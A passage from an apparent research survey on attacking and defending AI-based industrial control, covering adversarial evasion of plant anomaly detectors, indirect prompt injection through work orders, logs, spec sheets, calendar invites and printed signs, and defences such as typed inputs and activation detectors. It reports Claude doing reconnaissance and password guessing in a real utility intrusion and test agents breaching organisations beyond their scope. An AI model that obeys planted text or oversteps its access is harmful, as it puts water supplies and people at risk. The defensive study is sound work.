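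An attacker can change each pixel of a photograph independently, as long as the result looks the same to a person, but a plant's readings depend on each other. Erba and Tippenhauer call agreement between sensors "spatial consistency" and a plausible course over time "temporal consistency". In the tank, a false rise of 0.1 metres in one second would mean that 1,000 litres had come from a pump that delivers at most 50 litres per second. A pump's status is either on or off, so an attacker can't change it by 1%.

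Gradient steps meant to reduce the alarm signal can increase it when a detector predicts the next reading. The detector compares each false reading with its prediction and then uses that reading as input for its next prediction, so changing the reading also moves the attacker's target. For one SWaT flow sensor, *Adversarial Attacks on Time-Series Intrusion Detection for Industrial Control Systems* found that the attacker had to step in the opposite direction to the gradient to reduce the alarm signal.

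Written rules can detect attacks by checking whether readings are consistent with each other. One of 23 rules for SWaT requires the inlet valve to be open within 12 seconds of the first tank's level reaching 500 millimetres or less. These rules caught 88.12% of the attacks that Jia and colleagues had designed only to fool the neural network detector. Jia and colleagues then searched for changes to the reported pump and valve states that would satisfy the rules, using only the rule checker's pass or fail results. The adapted attacks passed the rules and reduced the detector's accuracy to 39.56%, about 11 percentage points higher than under the attacks that ignored the rules.

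In *Constrained Adversarial Perturbation*, Nishad, Mukhoty and colleagues (2025) built the constraints into the gradient search. They counted an attack as successful only if it changed the classifier's output and kept the readings consistent with a linear relationship learned from normal data, like the one that links the three meters in the triangular grid. Ordinary PGD succeeded on 32.8% of SWaT samples and 1.0% of WADI samples. The constrained search, also white-box, succeeded on 91.2% and 25.6%.

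The SWaT figure probably overstates the danger, because one learned relationship is a much weaker check than the full physics of a plant. Nishad and colleagues also found a single perturbation that worked on 49.6% of unseen SWaT samples. Those samples were all normal readings, so the result measures false alarms and does not show that an attacker could hide anything.

Correlated sensors can help the attacker as well. If a detector predicts one sensor's readings from those of its neighbours, an attacker who cannot reach that sensor can still change the prediction by altering the neighbours' readings. *Budgeted Indirect Adversarial Attack on Graph-Based Anomaly Detection in Sensor Networks* (2025) develops such an attack for an attacker who knows which sensors the detector links.

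Physical rules also miss attacks that keep the readings physically possible. In *Physics-Attested Federated Learning* (2026), only 20 of 35 labelled SWaT attacks clearly broke a set of nine rules. Those 20 included most of the longer attacks and made up 82% of the attack data. Only 0.36% of the normal data broke a rule.

### Training detectors on forged attacks

Adversarial training is harder to apply to detectors than to the voltage controller. Erba and colleagues point out that an autoencoder of this kind learns only from normal data, so it has no attack class to which a defender could add forged examples. The alternative is to train a separate classifier to recognise forgeries.

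Jia and colleagues built two such classifiers. On SWaT data, both were about 99% accurate when the forgeries had the same noise level in training and testing. When trained on 10% sensor noise and tested on 1%, both were 50% accurate, no better than guessing. Classifiers trained on the weaker noise also worked on the stronger noise, which suggests that defenders should train on the smallest perturbations they can generate. Even then, one classifier did noticeably worse when the attacker also changed actuator states.

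Mustafa, Khan and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Sample Generation for Anomaly Detection in Industrial Control Systems*, report a more encouraging result, also on SWaT. They used a white-box method that changes the inputs that most influence a network's output to generate 112,480 adversarial samples from recorded attacks. They added these samples to normal data, trained three kinds of decision-tree model, and reported up to 95% accuracy on the recorded attacks.

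That figure means little because 88% of the test data was normal. A model that never raises an alarm would score 88%, and one of the three, a random forest, did that. The best model detected 34,060 of 53,900 rows of attack data, or 63%, with no false alarms. The training samples were also altered copies of the attacks in the test, so the model may detect less than 63% of a new attack. Mustafa and colleagues say that adversarial samples significantly reduce detection, but they give no detection rates before and after.

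None of these defences has a guarantee like the one for the proportional rule. *Physics-Constrained Digital Twins for Sensor Integrity in Urban Pedestrian Flow* (2026), which reviews attacks on learned detectors, found only one formal guarantee. That guarantee relies on a measure of how much two series of readings differ once they are aligned in time, not on a physical law.

### When the attacker can choose a route

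A Lipschitz bound covers one model at one moment, but many systems use several models in turn. *Data Manipulation Attacks Against Machine Learning Integrated Cyber-Physical Systems* (Choi, Alfeld and Ma, preprint, 10 November 2026) studies an attacker who can fool each model only some of the time. It describes the target as a state machine, a set of modes with actions that lead from one mode to another. Its example is a self-driving car guided by different models in different modes, such as keeping its lane, passing, slowing down, parking and standing still.

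The attacker knows the state machine, wants the car to reach a particular mode, and knows the chance α of forcing each action. If an attempt fails, the car does what it would have done anyway. When the attacker tries to force action a in mode s, the probability that the car moves to mode s′ is

α × [a leads to s′] + (1 − α) × P(s′ | s)

The bracket equals 1 if action a leads to s′ and 0 otherwise, and P(s′ | s) is the probability of moving from s to s′ without an attack. The attacker receives a reward for reaching the target, discounted so that reaching it sooner is worth more. Choi and colleagues solve this as a Markov decision process, the framework that reinforcement learning uses. The solution is an attack policy that gives the best action to attempt in each mode.

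An attacker's best first step depends on the steps that follow. Suppose the attacker gets one attempt at each step and any failure ends the attack. A route with success chances of 0.8 and then 0.2 works with probability 0.16, while a route with chances of 0.5 and then 0.6 works with probability 0.30, so the route with the easier first step is the worse choice. In the car example, a fake obstacle may be easy to create, but a car tuned to drive around obstacles will not stop for it. An attacker who wants the car to stop might have to fake a blockage across several lanes.

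A defender who tests each model separately could therefore strengthen the wrong one. Halving the 0.8 to 0.4 leaves the attacker's best chance at 0.30, because the attacker was not going to use that route, while halving the 0.6 to 0.3 cuts it to 0.16.

Choi and colleagues describe the paper as work in progress, and it contains no field tests. The model assumes the success chances, and measuring them on a real plant could set off alarms. It also omits attempts that cause an action neither the attacker nor the designer wanted. Choi and colleagues leave defence to future work, including how to redesign the state machine so that fewer routes lead to a dangerous mode.

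## The assumption that measurements and records carry no instructions

A false reading can make a conventional controller act on the wrong plant state, but it cannot change the controller's task. The water tank's PLC expects the measured level at one memory address and the setpoint at another. It treats the number 3.8 at the first address as a high water level and stops the pump, but treats the same number at the second address as a new setpoint and speeds the pump up. An attacker who can write only to the first address can falsify the level but cannot change the setpoint.

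That attacker can still do harm, as earlier examples showed, but only by changing the pump's speed. A false level reading cannot make the PLC silence an alarm or open a valve.

### Why a language model has no such boundary

A language model has no separate addresses for goals and data. Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues (2025), in *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation*, write its output as

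F(p ‖ d)

where F is the model, p is the developer's prompt, d is the data to work on, and ‖ means joining two pieces of text end to end. The model computes each new token from the whole joined sequence. If d contains a sentence that reads like an instruction, the model may follow it. This attack is called indirect prompt injection, and Xu, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM agents security duality*, call the underlying failure "instruction boundary collapse".

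Developers can put tags around the data and train the model to give less weight to instructions inside them. This makes injection less likely to work, but the model learns the preference from examples and nothing enforces it.

Ordinary software enforces a boundary between data and instructions. *Prompt Flow Integrity to Prevent Privilege Escalation in LLM Agents* (2025) gives the example of the no-execute bit, with which a processor marks regions of memory as data and refuses to run anything stored there. This enforcement is imperfect, and attackers have long exploited bugs that let data run as code. Programmers can repair those bugs because they break a boundary that exists in the design, but F(p ‖ d) has no such boundary.

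### The text an industrial model reads

An agent in a plant may read far more text than measurements, and many people can write it.

| Text | Usual writer | How an attacker's words could get in |
|---|---|---|
| Tag descriptions, the short labels attached to each measurement | Engineers and system integrators | An imported configuration file |
| Alarm and shift notes | Operators | A stolen account, or text copied from an e-mail |
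| Work orders and tickets | Maintenance staff and contractors | A contractor's portal or a fault-report form |
| Runbooks, wiki pages and manuals | Engineers and vendors | An edited page or a false vendor update |
| Network and security logs | Software, automatically | Any request sent to a server that the attacker can reach |
| Specification and safety data sheets | Suppliers | The supplier, or anyone who alters the file on its way |
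| Camera images | Nobody | A printed sign in view of the camera |

Several of these channels appear in *NetInjectBench* (2026), a set of tests for agents that run computer networks. Its planted texts include false approvals, emergencies and vendor notices. The rows on tag descriptions and shift notes are inferences from how plants store text, and none of the experiments below tests them. There is little direct evidence even for computer operations. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026), a survey, cites one direct test of manipulated telemetry on an operations agent and notes that much of the other evidence comes from general-purpose agents.

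### A false level and a false work order

Suppose a language model chooses the tank's setpoint after reading the level, the demand forecast and the open work orders. An attacker who subtracts 0.5 metres from the level readings raises the water to 2.5 metres. When the attacker stops, the proportional rule returns the level to within 4 centimetres of 2 metres in 15 minutes.

A second attacker leaves the sensor alone and files a work order claiming that the engineering department has approved a target of 3.8 metres. If the model follows it, the PLC fills the tank up to the float switch. A residual test detects nothing because every reading is true. The work order also stays in the database. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026) notes that a planted calendar entry can take effect again whenever an assistant retrieves it, although this is not guaranteed. The same should be true of a planted work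 order.

The false work order also gives the attacker more choice. The attacker could use it to request anything the agent's tools allow, such as leaving the tank out of the morning report, without doing the arithmetic that a false level requires.

Some false records contain no instruction. For example, a false note that the level sensor reads a metre low could fool a careful engineer. Even a perfect boundary between instructions and data would not stop such lies, which Jacob and colleagues exclude from their definition of prompt injection.

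### Planted text in security logs

The log is the easiest channel in the table for an attacker to use, because a server records whatever a stranger sends it. Pandey and Bhujang (2026), in *Poisoning the Watchtower*, tested whether text in logs could mislead a model that helps security analysts. They generated artificial logs of attacks such as password guessing, planted text in one field of each, and gave them to GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024. The model had to label each event, summarise it or recommend a response. They tested all 48 combinations of these three tasks, four kinds of planted text and four levels of defence, with 120 malicious logs in each.

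Blunt demands to ignore earlier instructions never got an attack labelled harmless, although a simulator that Pandey and Bhujang had calibrated on older research predicted they would succeed 92% of the time against a model with no defence. When the model had no defence, false claims of authority, such as a note claiming to be from an administrator, worked on 68% of labels, and text that imitated the end of the log followed by an official verdict worked on 96% of summaries. The table gives the success rate of the most effective kind of text in each case.

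| Defence | Labels | Summaries | Recommended responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68% | 96% | 39% |
| Tags marking each field as untrusted | 17% | 75% | 37% |
| Tags and a keyword filter | 22% | 35% | 21% |
| Tags and a fixed choice of answers | 33% | 38% | 20% |

Pandey and Bhujang report that average attack success fell from 26.6% with no defence to 11.8% when the model had to choose from a fixed list of answers. That average understates the risk because it includes two kinds of text that almost always failed, which an attacker would stop using. The list limits what the model can write, but the model still processes the planted text, which can lead it to choose the wrong answer.

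With the planted verdict, the undefended summaries omitted the attack, played it down or stated that no action was needed. None explicitly described the event as harmless, so a monitor that searched for the word "benign" would have missed nearly all of them.

### Planted text in supplier documents

*When the Spec Sheet Lies* (Watson, Bücheler and Richards, 2026) studied documents closer to a plant's daily work. Five models converted artificial source documents into structured records for six tasks, including product data, chemical hazard summaries and maintenance work orders. The documents contained planted instructions to falsify a value, omit information, leak a confidential item, break the required format or do something else entirely. The attacks succeeded in 1,953 of 3,000 trials (65.1%).

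That overall rate depends heavily on which models were tested. Between 83.8% and 89.7% of the attacks succeeded against three small open-weight models from 2023 and 2024, compared with 55.8% against GPT-4o and 10.7% against a Claude Sonnet model. Watson and colleagues call this last model 4.6 Sonnet in one place and Sonnet 5 in another. Half the trials also added the text to the end of the prompt, which a supplier could not do. When the text was inside the document, the success rate was 57.0%.

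Requests to falsify a value worked best, succeeding in 97% of the maintenance trials, in every trial on GPT-4o and in 45% of those on Claude. Watson and colleagues suggest that such a request looks like the corrections users routinely ask for. A technician's note that the pump's rated pressure should read 6 bar instead of 4 could be a genuine correction or an attack, and the wording would be the same in either case.

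Software scored the attacks crudely, by searching the output for planted markers. In one procurement task, Claude kept the genuine price of $11,040 and warned of an attempt in the document to change it to one cent. A text search could count such a warning as a successful attack if the warning repeats the marker, so the 45% figure may be too high. Watson and colleagues tested no defences, although they think a strict output format made some attacks harder.

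Both studies measured advice and paperwork. The logs and documents were artificial, and no model could operate anything.

### A calendar invitation that opens the windows

Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025) give the clearest demonstration on real equipment in *Invitation Is All You Need!*. They attacked assistants built on Google's Gemini in a home by sending calendar invitations with instructions in the title. The victim asked about upcoming events, the assistant retrieved the title, and when the victim later thanked it, the assistant switched on the boiler, opened the windows or turned on the lights.

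Google had given the assistant separate agents for the calendar and the home devices. Each agent kept its working text private, and only a central model could start them. But the calendar agent returned its results to the central model as free text, so the planted title reached the only component allowed to call the home agent.

Nassi and colleagues demonstrated the attacks only on their own accounts and devices. After they informed Google in February 2025, it added confirmation requests for sensitive actions, classifiers to detect injected text, and stricter handling of links. The demonstrations show that text from a stranger could move physical equipment through a commercial product. The paper reports no success rates, so it is unclear how often the attacks would have worked before Google's changes or would work now.

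### Signs that a robot reads

Robots that plan with vision-language models, which take both images and text, can read instructions from their surroundings. In *Hijacking Robots with a Piece of Paper*, Samarakoon, Muthugala and colleagues (2026) photographed a real robot's workspace with fruit, vegetables and three coloured baskets. They placed one of 20 printed notes on the table and asked a model to plan where the arm should put a piece of fruit. Over 5,670 trials, including some with a harmless note, the planted notes worked in 27.0% of attempts on GPT-4o, 29.4% on Gemini 2.5 Flash and 5.0% on Qwen3-VL-32B. The trials tested only the models' plans and did not move the arm.

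Notes that looked like ordinary labels never worked. Notes written as if they came from an operator or a safety system worked on GPT-4o and Gemini in 57 to 80% of attempts, depending on the command. Notes that rewrote the sorting rule worked only when the operator's command had stated a rule, so a more detailed command made the robot easier to redirect. In 99.9% of the successful attacks, the model's explanation mentioned the note. The models read the notes correctly but gave them too much weight, so the notes were not adversarial perturbations.

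*CHAI* (Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues, 2025) tested the driving commands GPT-4o gave a small robotic vehicle in response to photographs from its camera, with another vehicle blocking its path. Without a sign, GPT-4o wrongly ordered the vehicle forward in 4.28% of cases. The rate was 87.76% with a printed sign on the obstacle and 92.50% with a sign beside the path. These rates count commands, not collisions. The attackers had optimised the signs' wording and appearance in advance. In one case, GPT-4o wrote that moving could cause a collision, then cited the sign as evidence that moving was safe.

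Burbano and colleagues also ran a closed-loop test, but in simulation. Their drone always chose the clear one of two roofs until they added a sign to the one covered in debris, after which it landed there in 92% of runs. Other robot tests, such as those in *When Prompts Control Robots* (2026), skip the camera and insert the planted text directly into the model's observations. This gives only an upper bound on the attack's success rate, because a model using a real camera will misread some signs.

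None of these experiments involved an industrial plant, and most used models that are now at least one generation old. The experiments show that the failure can reach physical equipment, but the rates apply only to the models and texts tested.

### Filtering text, and what it removes

The simplest defence is a warning in the prompt to disregard any text in the scene. In Samarakoon and colleagues' test, this cut the attack success rate to 0.3% on Gemini and 6.7% on GPT-4o. Under one of the commands, GPT-4o still followed two of the notes every time. Asking the same model in a separate call whether the plan matched the command cut the rate to 2.9% on Gemini and 4.1% on GPT-4o. Painting over all text in the image before passing it to the model stopped every attack.

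Painting over text also removes labels that the robot may need, such as those on medicines or warehouse shelves. *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!* (2026) illustrates the difficulty with a real robot arm. In one demonstration, GPT-4o ignored a handwritten warning about wet paint and moved a toy anyway. In another, it refused a legitimate request because a nearby artwork told the viewer to stop. A filter that removed all text would prevent the mistaken refusal, but the model could then never heed the wet-paint warning.

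Plant records have the same problem. A work order may contain an instruction to keep the pump off because a diver is inspecting the tank, and the agent ought to follow it. A filter would have to determine whether the instruction is genuine, which depends on who wrote it and whether that person had the authority, and the text alone does not establish either.

Comparing a record with an independent source is more promising, and *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* recommends such checks against manipulated telemetry. For the tank, software could check the engineering department's register for the claimed approval of a 3.8-metre target before the model receives the work order.

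### Typed inputs and closed lists of actions

Jacob and colleagues instead restrict the form of the data. What they call a quarantined model reads the untrusted text but cannot act, while a privileged model chooses actions without ever receiving the text. The quarantined model may pass the privileged model only whole numbers, decimal numbers, true-or-false values and choices from a list the developer wrote in advance.

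In their online shopping agent, the quarantined model turns each customer review into two scores, for how strongly the review supports the product and how relevant it is. A malicious review can produce a false score but cannot pass the privileged model an instruction to buy something else. They also limit the length of lists, because a long list of numbers could spell out a sentence letter by letter. They report that successful injections fell to zero in three case studies, which follows largely from the design and does not depend on the model's judgement.

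The same rule would have blocked the calendar attack. The calendar agent could have passed on each event's time and duration as numbers and stored its title in a variable that the user can read but the central model cannot.

For the tank, the quarantined model might reduce each work order to a type chosen from a list, a requested target and a start time. The false work order could then contain only those fields, but its target could still be 3.8 metres, because 3.8 is a valid decimal number. Restricting the input to typed fields prevents new tasks but not false values, so the fields also need limits, such as a target between 1.5 and 2.5 metres.

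Developers can also restrict the model's output. *Constrained-Action AI Remediation for SIEM/XDR via a NeMo-Guardrails Proxy* (2026) describes a security agent whose model can only pick from a closed list of intents. Ordinary software then uses a template to turn the chosen intent into a command, and checks each argument before sending the command. The model cannot compose a command, but planted text might still cause it to pick the wrong intent. A separate check between the model and the equipment should determine whether a permitted action is safe in the plant's present condition.

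### Detectors that look inside the model

A detector tries to recognise an attack and block it, leaving other text untouched. Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *PVDetector*, base theirs on the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing text. They run the model on about 30 pairs of requests, one prohibited and one allowed, and record the activations h at the last token. In each layer they calculate

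v = average of (h for the prohibited request − h for the allowed request)

score = (h · v) / |v|

The vector v points from allowed towards prohibited requests, and the score measures how far a new request lies in that direction. The detector combines the scores from selected layers and blocks the request if the total exceeds a threshold. The method relies on the idea that an attack can change what the model writes while leaving traces of the conflict with the model's rules in the activations.

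One test of PVDetector used a simulated production-line monitoring agent that let users read data but not change them. The test made 100 prohibited requests with each of five attack methods. PVDetector missed none, while a rival detector missed 79% of the requests made with one method. Zero misses in 100 attempts is compatible with a true miss rate of up to about 3%. PVDetector also blocked 3.67% of legitimate requests, which would mean about 53 false alarms a day for an agent that receives one legitimate request a minute. In a separate test on a recipe assistant, attackers who knew how PVDetector worked and optimised against it failed to evade it in 50 attempts.

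These results transfer poorly to false work orders. Wang and colleagues put their attacks in the user's request, not in a record that the agent retrieves. Their detector flags requests that break the agent's rules, but an agent whose job is to set the tank's target breaks no rule by changing it to 3.8 metres. The detector also needs access to the model's activations, which a plant using a hosted model normally does not have.

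### Restoring the assumption with numbers alone

The surest way to restore the original assumption is to give the model only numbers. The developer writes a fixed prompt with slots for the level, the demand forecast and the hour, and ordinary software fills each slot after checking that the value is a number within its permitted range. In F(p ‖ d), the attacker can then change values in d but cannot add a sentence to it. A false level can still mislead the model about the tank, as it can mislead the PLC, but d contains no text that could give the model a new goal.

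The protection does not prevent small errors in the numbers from having large effects, or a backdoor from responding to a particular combination of readings. It also requires that the attacker have no access to the developer's prompt.

The greater drawback is that the model can no longer take account of a diver in the tank, a sensor replaced by a contractor or a festival that will double demand on Saturday, unless an engineer has foreseen the event and provided a number or a switch for it. Reading written notes about such events is a main reason to use a language model. When all the inputs are numbers, a conventional optimiser or a small neural controller can often do the same job, and either is easier to verify.

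## Assumptions about who the attacker is

Most research on conventional control systems assumes that an attacker must understand the physical process and connect to the control network, and that a component is harmless until somebody tampers with it. Learned components weaken all three assumptions, although none was ever fully true of conventional plants. For example, the attacker who filed the false work order for a 3.8-metre water level did not need to understand the tank or connect to the control network.

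### Borrowing a model's knowledge of the plant

In the three-axis attack space described earlier, any knowledge of the plant used in an attack comes from the attacker. A language model that runs part of a plant already has much of this knowledge, because its inputs include the manuals, forecasts and logs. An attacker who can steer the model can use this knowledge without learning it.

Suppose the tank's customers draw 60 litres a second for 20 minutes every morning, three times the usual rate. With the normal target of 2 metres, the pump speeds up as the water falls, and about 26 centimetres remain at the end of the peak. With a target of 1.5 metres, the tank runs dry after 16 minutes. The lower target looks harmless and falls within the limits of 1.5 to 2.5 metres suggested earlier for work orders. An attacker could find it unaided only by knowing the tank's area, the pump's limit, the controller's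 gain, and the size and length of the morning peak.

An agent that sets the target may have access to all of these. If an attacker planted a note claiming that another reservoir would cover the morning peak and asking for the tank to be kept as low as the rules allow, the model would work out the setpoint. In Du and Chan's notation, θ = Λ(D, c), this attacker changes only the context c, and the model Λ produces the harmful setpoint θ that a conventional attacker would have to calculate.

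The model's abilities can also hinder the attacker. A model that can calculate when the tank will run dry may object to the request, so the attacker has to disguise the request's purpose, here with the lie about the other reservoir. In most of the experiments described earlier, the planted text asked for a particular false value or action, so they provide little evidence about how often a model would work out the harmful part by itself.

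Plant knowledge may also leak through public models. According to Help Net Security, Kaspersky's researchers believe that industrial firms are asking public models about their OT problems, and that attackers will eventually benefit from the knowledge that accumulates there. This prediction depends on what the vendors do with their customers' questions.

### The Monterrey intrusion

Attackers can also use a model of their own. Between December 2025 and February 2026, an unidentified attacker broke into nine Mexican government bodies and stole large amounts of data. One victim was the water and drainage utility that serves the Monterrey area. *AI in the Breach*, a report by the industrial security company Dragos, analyses more than 350 files from the campaign, most of them malicious scripts generated by AI.

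The attacker entered the utility's office network in January and told Claude, Anthropic's language model, to gather information about the network. Claude found a server running an industrial gateway, which passes data between the control system and the office network, and identified it as a valuable target. Dragos found that the attacker had no prior aim of attacking operational technology (OT) and showed no meaningful knowledge of it. Claude then studied the vendor's documentation, listed likely passwords and automatically tried them on the gateway. All the attempts failed, and Dragos found no evidence that the attacker got into the control system.

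Claude did most of the technical work. It wrote a 17,000-line program for exploring and moving through office networks and kept revising it as parts failed. OpenAI told Infosecurity Magazine (*OpenAI and Anthropic LLMs Used in Critical Infrastructure Cyber-Attack, Warns Dragos*) that the attacker had used its GPT-4.1 model to analyse and summarise stolen material, and that it had banned the accounts.

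Opinions differ on how much difference the models made. Rahul Powar, who runs the security company Red Sift, says in WaterWorld's *Cyberattackers used AI to map pathways into water utility OT systems* that generative AI is lowering the barrier to entry "almost to zero". Dragos says the models did in hours what usually takes days or weeks, but that they used publicly documented techniques and added no new ability to attack industrial equipment.

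The evidence fits Dragos's view better, since a decent password was enough to stop the attack. Claude identified the computer that mattered, which helps an attacker who would otherwise have overlooked it. But the intrusion ended before anyone needed to know which pump to stop or which valve to open, so it provides no evidence about whether a model could have supplied that knowledge.

### AI-generated scripts for Siemens controllers

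Another campaign targets the controllers directly. In August 2026, five American agencies, including NSA, CISA and FBI, published *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (2026). Attackers were using public scanning services to find Siemens PLCs reachable from the internet, then logging in to those with default or barely configured logins. Their AI-generated scripts posed as ordinary monitoring tools while reading and writing the controllers' stored data. The targeted models include a series of safety controllers.

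The agencies think the attackers are probably doing reconnaissance and preparing to cause disruption later. *U.S. Agencies Warn of Hackers Actively Attacking Siemens S7 PLCs*, from the Center for Infrastructure Security in the Era of AI, also describes mainly reconnaissance, development and testing, with no confirmed destructive attacks.

NSA, CISA and FBI also say that AI dramatically reduces the expertise and time needed to write such scripts. That is plausible, but they do not name any attackers, say how many controllers were affected, or compare these scripts with ones written by hand. A working script also does not give attackers the process knowledge that most of them lack.

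### From network access to physical effect in PLCBench

Zhou and colleagues tested whether an attacker who has reached a controller can cause a lasting physical effect, which neither campaign has demonstrated. They connected four commercial PLCs to four simulated processes, including a water tank and a heating process. They gave an AI agent network access to the PLC, a description of the process and a harmful goal, but not the controller's program or a list of which stored values affected the process. A run counted as a success only if records the agent could not see showed that the simulated process stayed in the harmful condition for 30 seconds.

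The agents succeeded in 75 of 240 runs (31.3%). GPT 5.5 succeeded in 38 of its 48 runs, while the other four models together succeeded in 37 of 192. Every combination of PLC and process had at least one success.

The agents learned about the plant by changing a value and watching how the process responded. In 98 runs they never obtained a valid reading from the PLC. In another 62, they changed a value that mattered but could not keep the process in the harmful condition. Among runs in which the agents changed a value that mattered, the success rate rose from 44.2% to 64.0% when the researchers gave them more detailed information about the process, though this comparison covered only two PLCs and three processes. Zhou and colleagues therefore recommend that access to detailed monitoring data should not automatically include permission to write, although an agent that runs a plant would normally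 have both.

These results make it hard to rely on an attacker's ignorance, but the percentages do not transfer to working plants. The processes were simulated, the agents started with network access, and the study included no operators to respond. Trial and error is also riskier in a real plant, where a failed attempt may trip the process and alert the staff.

### How a cloud model reaches the pump

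Plants have traditionally relied on distance as well as obscurity. An outsider who wants to change the tank's setpoint has to get from the internet to the business network at Purdue levels 4 and 5, then through the site systems at level 3 to the equipment below. A cloud-hosted model with a write path already has an authorized route through these levels. In the SANS survey described earlier, about a quarter of the deployments in operation had a known path into the control system.

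For the tank, a typical arrangement might look like this.

| Link | Purdue level | Who usually controls it | What an attacker there could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level sensor and PLC | 0 and 1 | The water company, often with the integrator that programmed the PLC | Change the readings or the pump command directly |
| Operator screens and historian | 2 and 3 | The water company, with remote access for vendors | Falsify the data the model receives |
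| Gateway to the business network | Between 3 and 4 | OT staff, IT staff or the automation vendor | Alter data going out or setpoints coming in |
| Work-order system | 4 | The IT department, with accounts for contractors | Plant a false record |
| Cloud platform running the agent's software | Outside the plant | A cloud provider and an automation vendor | Change the agent's instructions or permissions |
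| Language model | Outside the plant | The model's vendor | Replace or alter the model |

The water company directly controls only part of this chain. If someone at the cloud platform changes the target, the new setpoint arrives through an approved connection, with valid credentials and in the correct format. The attacker still needs a route to the pump, but somebody else built it and keeps it open. The false work order requires even less access, because the attacker only has to get text into a system that the model reads. Computer scientists use the term "confused deputy" for a program that misuses its authority on an outsider's behalf.

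Conventional plants already depended on links that other companies controlled. *The Password Was Still the Factory Default*, a newsletter article by Hammer that draws on federal documents, describes vendors who log in from other states and transformers that send measurements to their manufacturer's website. In January 2024, attackers guessed the password to a vendor-run control screen in Muleshoe, Texas, and a water storage tank overflowed for 30 to 45 minutes. The multi-agency Siemens advisory warns that owners who use outside integrators may not realise their controllers are exposed.

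A one-way gateway restores much of the plant's lost isolation. Its hardware lets data out of the plant but not in, and the Siemens advisory recommends such gateways for historian connections where appropriate. A cloud model that only gives advice can still work with this setup, but one that sets the target itself would have to send it back through the gateway, which blocks incoming data. Running that model on site would remove the cloud links, but false work orders would still reach it.

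### The case for fixing passwords first

Sceptics argue that AI distracts from much simpler weaknesses. Hammer says every confirmed cyber incident at an American water plant, pipeline or power facility exploited a basic security lapse, such as a factory password or a remote login left on. In the best-known example, in 2023, intruders got into an internet-connected controller that still had its original password at a water booster station near Aliquippa, Pennsylvania. Federal agencies counted at least 75 compromised controllers of the same make in the United States, at least 34 of them at water and wastewater systems. In 2024 the Environmental Protection Agency reported that over 70% of the water systems it had recently inspected were violating basic federal cyber security requirements.

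People who work in the field often agree. SANS blames exposed equipment, weak separation between networks and misplaced trust. In *How AI Is Transforming OT Security, Critical Infrastructure Threats* (Alspach, 2026), Doc McConnell, a former branch chief at CISA, says that much of what his field has encountered in OT required nothing particularly novel. Similarly, in Infosecurity Magazine's *ICS Operators Warned of AI-Driven Attacks on Siemens PLCs* (2026), OPSWAT's chief executive, Benny Czarny, says the lesson of the Siemens campaign is to stop giving attackers a path to critical systems. Both men work for security vendors, but their advice would apply whether or not a customer bought anything.

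The sceptics are right about the incidents so far. The Monterrey attack failed to get past a password, the Siemens attackers look for controllers with weak passwords, and the agents in PLCBench started with the access that passwords and firewalls are supposed to prevent. However, a list of confirmed incidents leaves out intruders whom nobody detected. AI may also change which plants are worth attacking. Victor Wieczorek of GuidePoint Security told Alspach that there may be only a dozen examples of some industrial systems in the world. Studying one used to be a poor investment for an attacker, but he says that with a language model it takes about three minutes and costs about three dollars. He offers these figures as an illustration and has not measured them, but if the cost falls close to that level, a small water company can no longer count on being too obscure to attack.

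Better passwords also do little about the false work order, since a contractor with a valid account could file it.

### Harm without an attacker

The 1.5-metre target that empties the tank could come from an attacker, a fault that corrupts the stored value, or an operator who asks the agent to cut overnight pumping costs without mentioning the morning peak. In each case the PLC receives the same number and customers run out of water at the same time, but the plant needs different measures to prevent each cause.

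| | Random fault | Attack | Harmful choice by an untampered model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where 1.5 metres comes from | A corrupted stored value | A planted note | An incomplete request from the operator |
| When it recurs | At random | When the attacker tries again | Whenever similar requests and conditions recur |
| Does a second, identical component help? | Usually | Only if the attack does not reach it | Rarely |
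| Does a check for altered files help? | Sometimes | Against altered programs, not planted text | No |

Duplicate equipment works well against random faults. If each of two sensors has a one in a thousand chance of failing on a given day, and the failures are independent, both fail on about one day in a million. Two copies of the same model don't fail independently. If an incomplete request leads one copy to choose a bad target of 1.5 metres, the other will probably choose it too, so the chance of both being wrong stays close to one in a thousand. This is less true of a language model that samples its tokens, because it may choose a bad target on one run and a good one on the next.

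Conventional components can also do harm without tampering, because programmers make mistakes and specifications omit things. Engineers install float switches partly for those reasons. But an engineer can list and examine the limited set of actions in a PLC program in advance, while an agent with several tools can combine those tools in ways that nobody considered.

AI agents under test have already exceeded their authorised scope on real computer systems. In 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to a report by the evaluation organisation METR. The same year, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests. No comparable case in a plant is widely known, but this is only weak reassurance because a plant would probably record one as a process upset or a bad setting rather than a security incident.

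### Four claims about embodied AI

*What Breaks Embodied AI Security* (Ma, Guo and colleagues, 2026) makes the fullest argument that untampered models create a new kind of danger. Embodied AI means systems that sense and act in the physical world, and most of the survey's examples are robots, vehicles and drones. The survey argues that neither attacks on language models nor traditional attacks on control systems explain many of these systems' failures. It makes four claims about why embodied AI is harder to secure, and each also applies to conventional plants to some extent.

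The first is that a decision can make sense in words and still be physically unsafe. A robot told to grasp a fragile glass quickly may accelerate so hard that the glass slips or breaks. Conventional controllers also accept unsafe commands, as the wrecked compressors at the Israeli food plant showed. The difference is that a language model turns intentions into numbers at every call, whereas an engineer used to do this before the plant started. Ma and colleagues cite tests in which leading models did substantially worse on physical safety than on text-only tasks.

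Ma and colleagues also claim that the same action can have very different consequences in different physical states, which has always been true of plants. Running the tank's pump at full speed for five minutes is harmless if the water starts at 1 metre, but if it starts at 3 metres, it reaches the float switch in less than three minutes. They conclude that checking an action once before it runs is fundamentally insufficient. That is too strong for a PLC, which reads the level again many times a second, but it is a reasonable concern for a model that chooses a target at midnight and does not run again until after the morning peak.

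In a control loop, small errors may grow or shrink as they pass through perception, decision and action. The third claim covers only the case where they grow. In the earlier tank examples, a constant sensor error shifted the level by the same amount and did not grow, while an excessive gain made deviations grow at every update. Engineers can calculate which will happen for a simple rule, but they have no general method for a loop that includes a language model.

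More usefully, Ma and colleagues point out that systems rarely pass uncertainty from one stage to the next. A grid's state estimator gives less weight to imprecise meters, but a language model may receive a reading of 1.98 metres with no indication that the sensor is failing, and choose a target as if the reading were exact.

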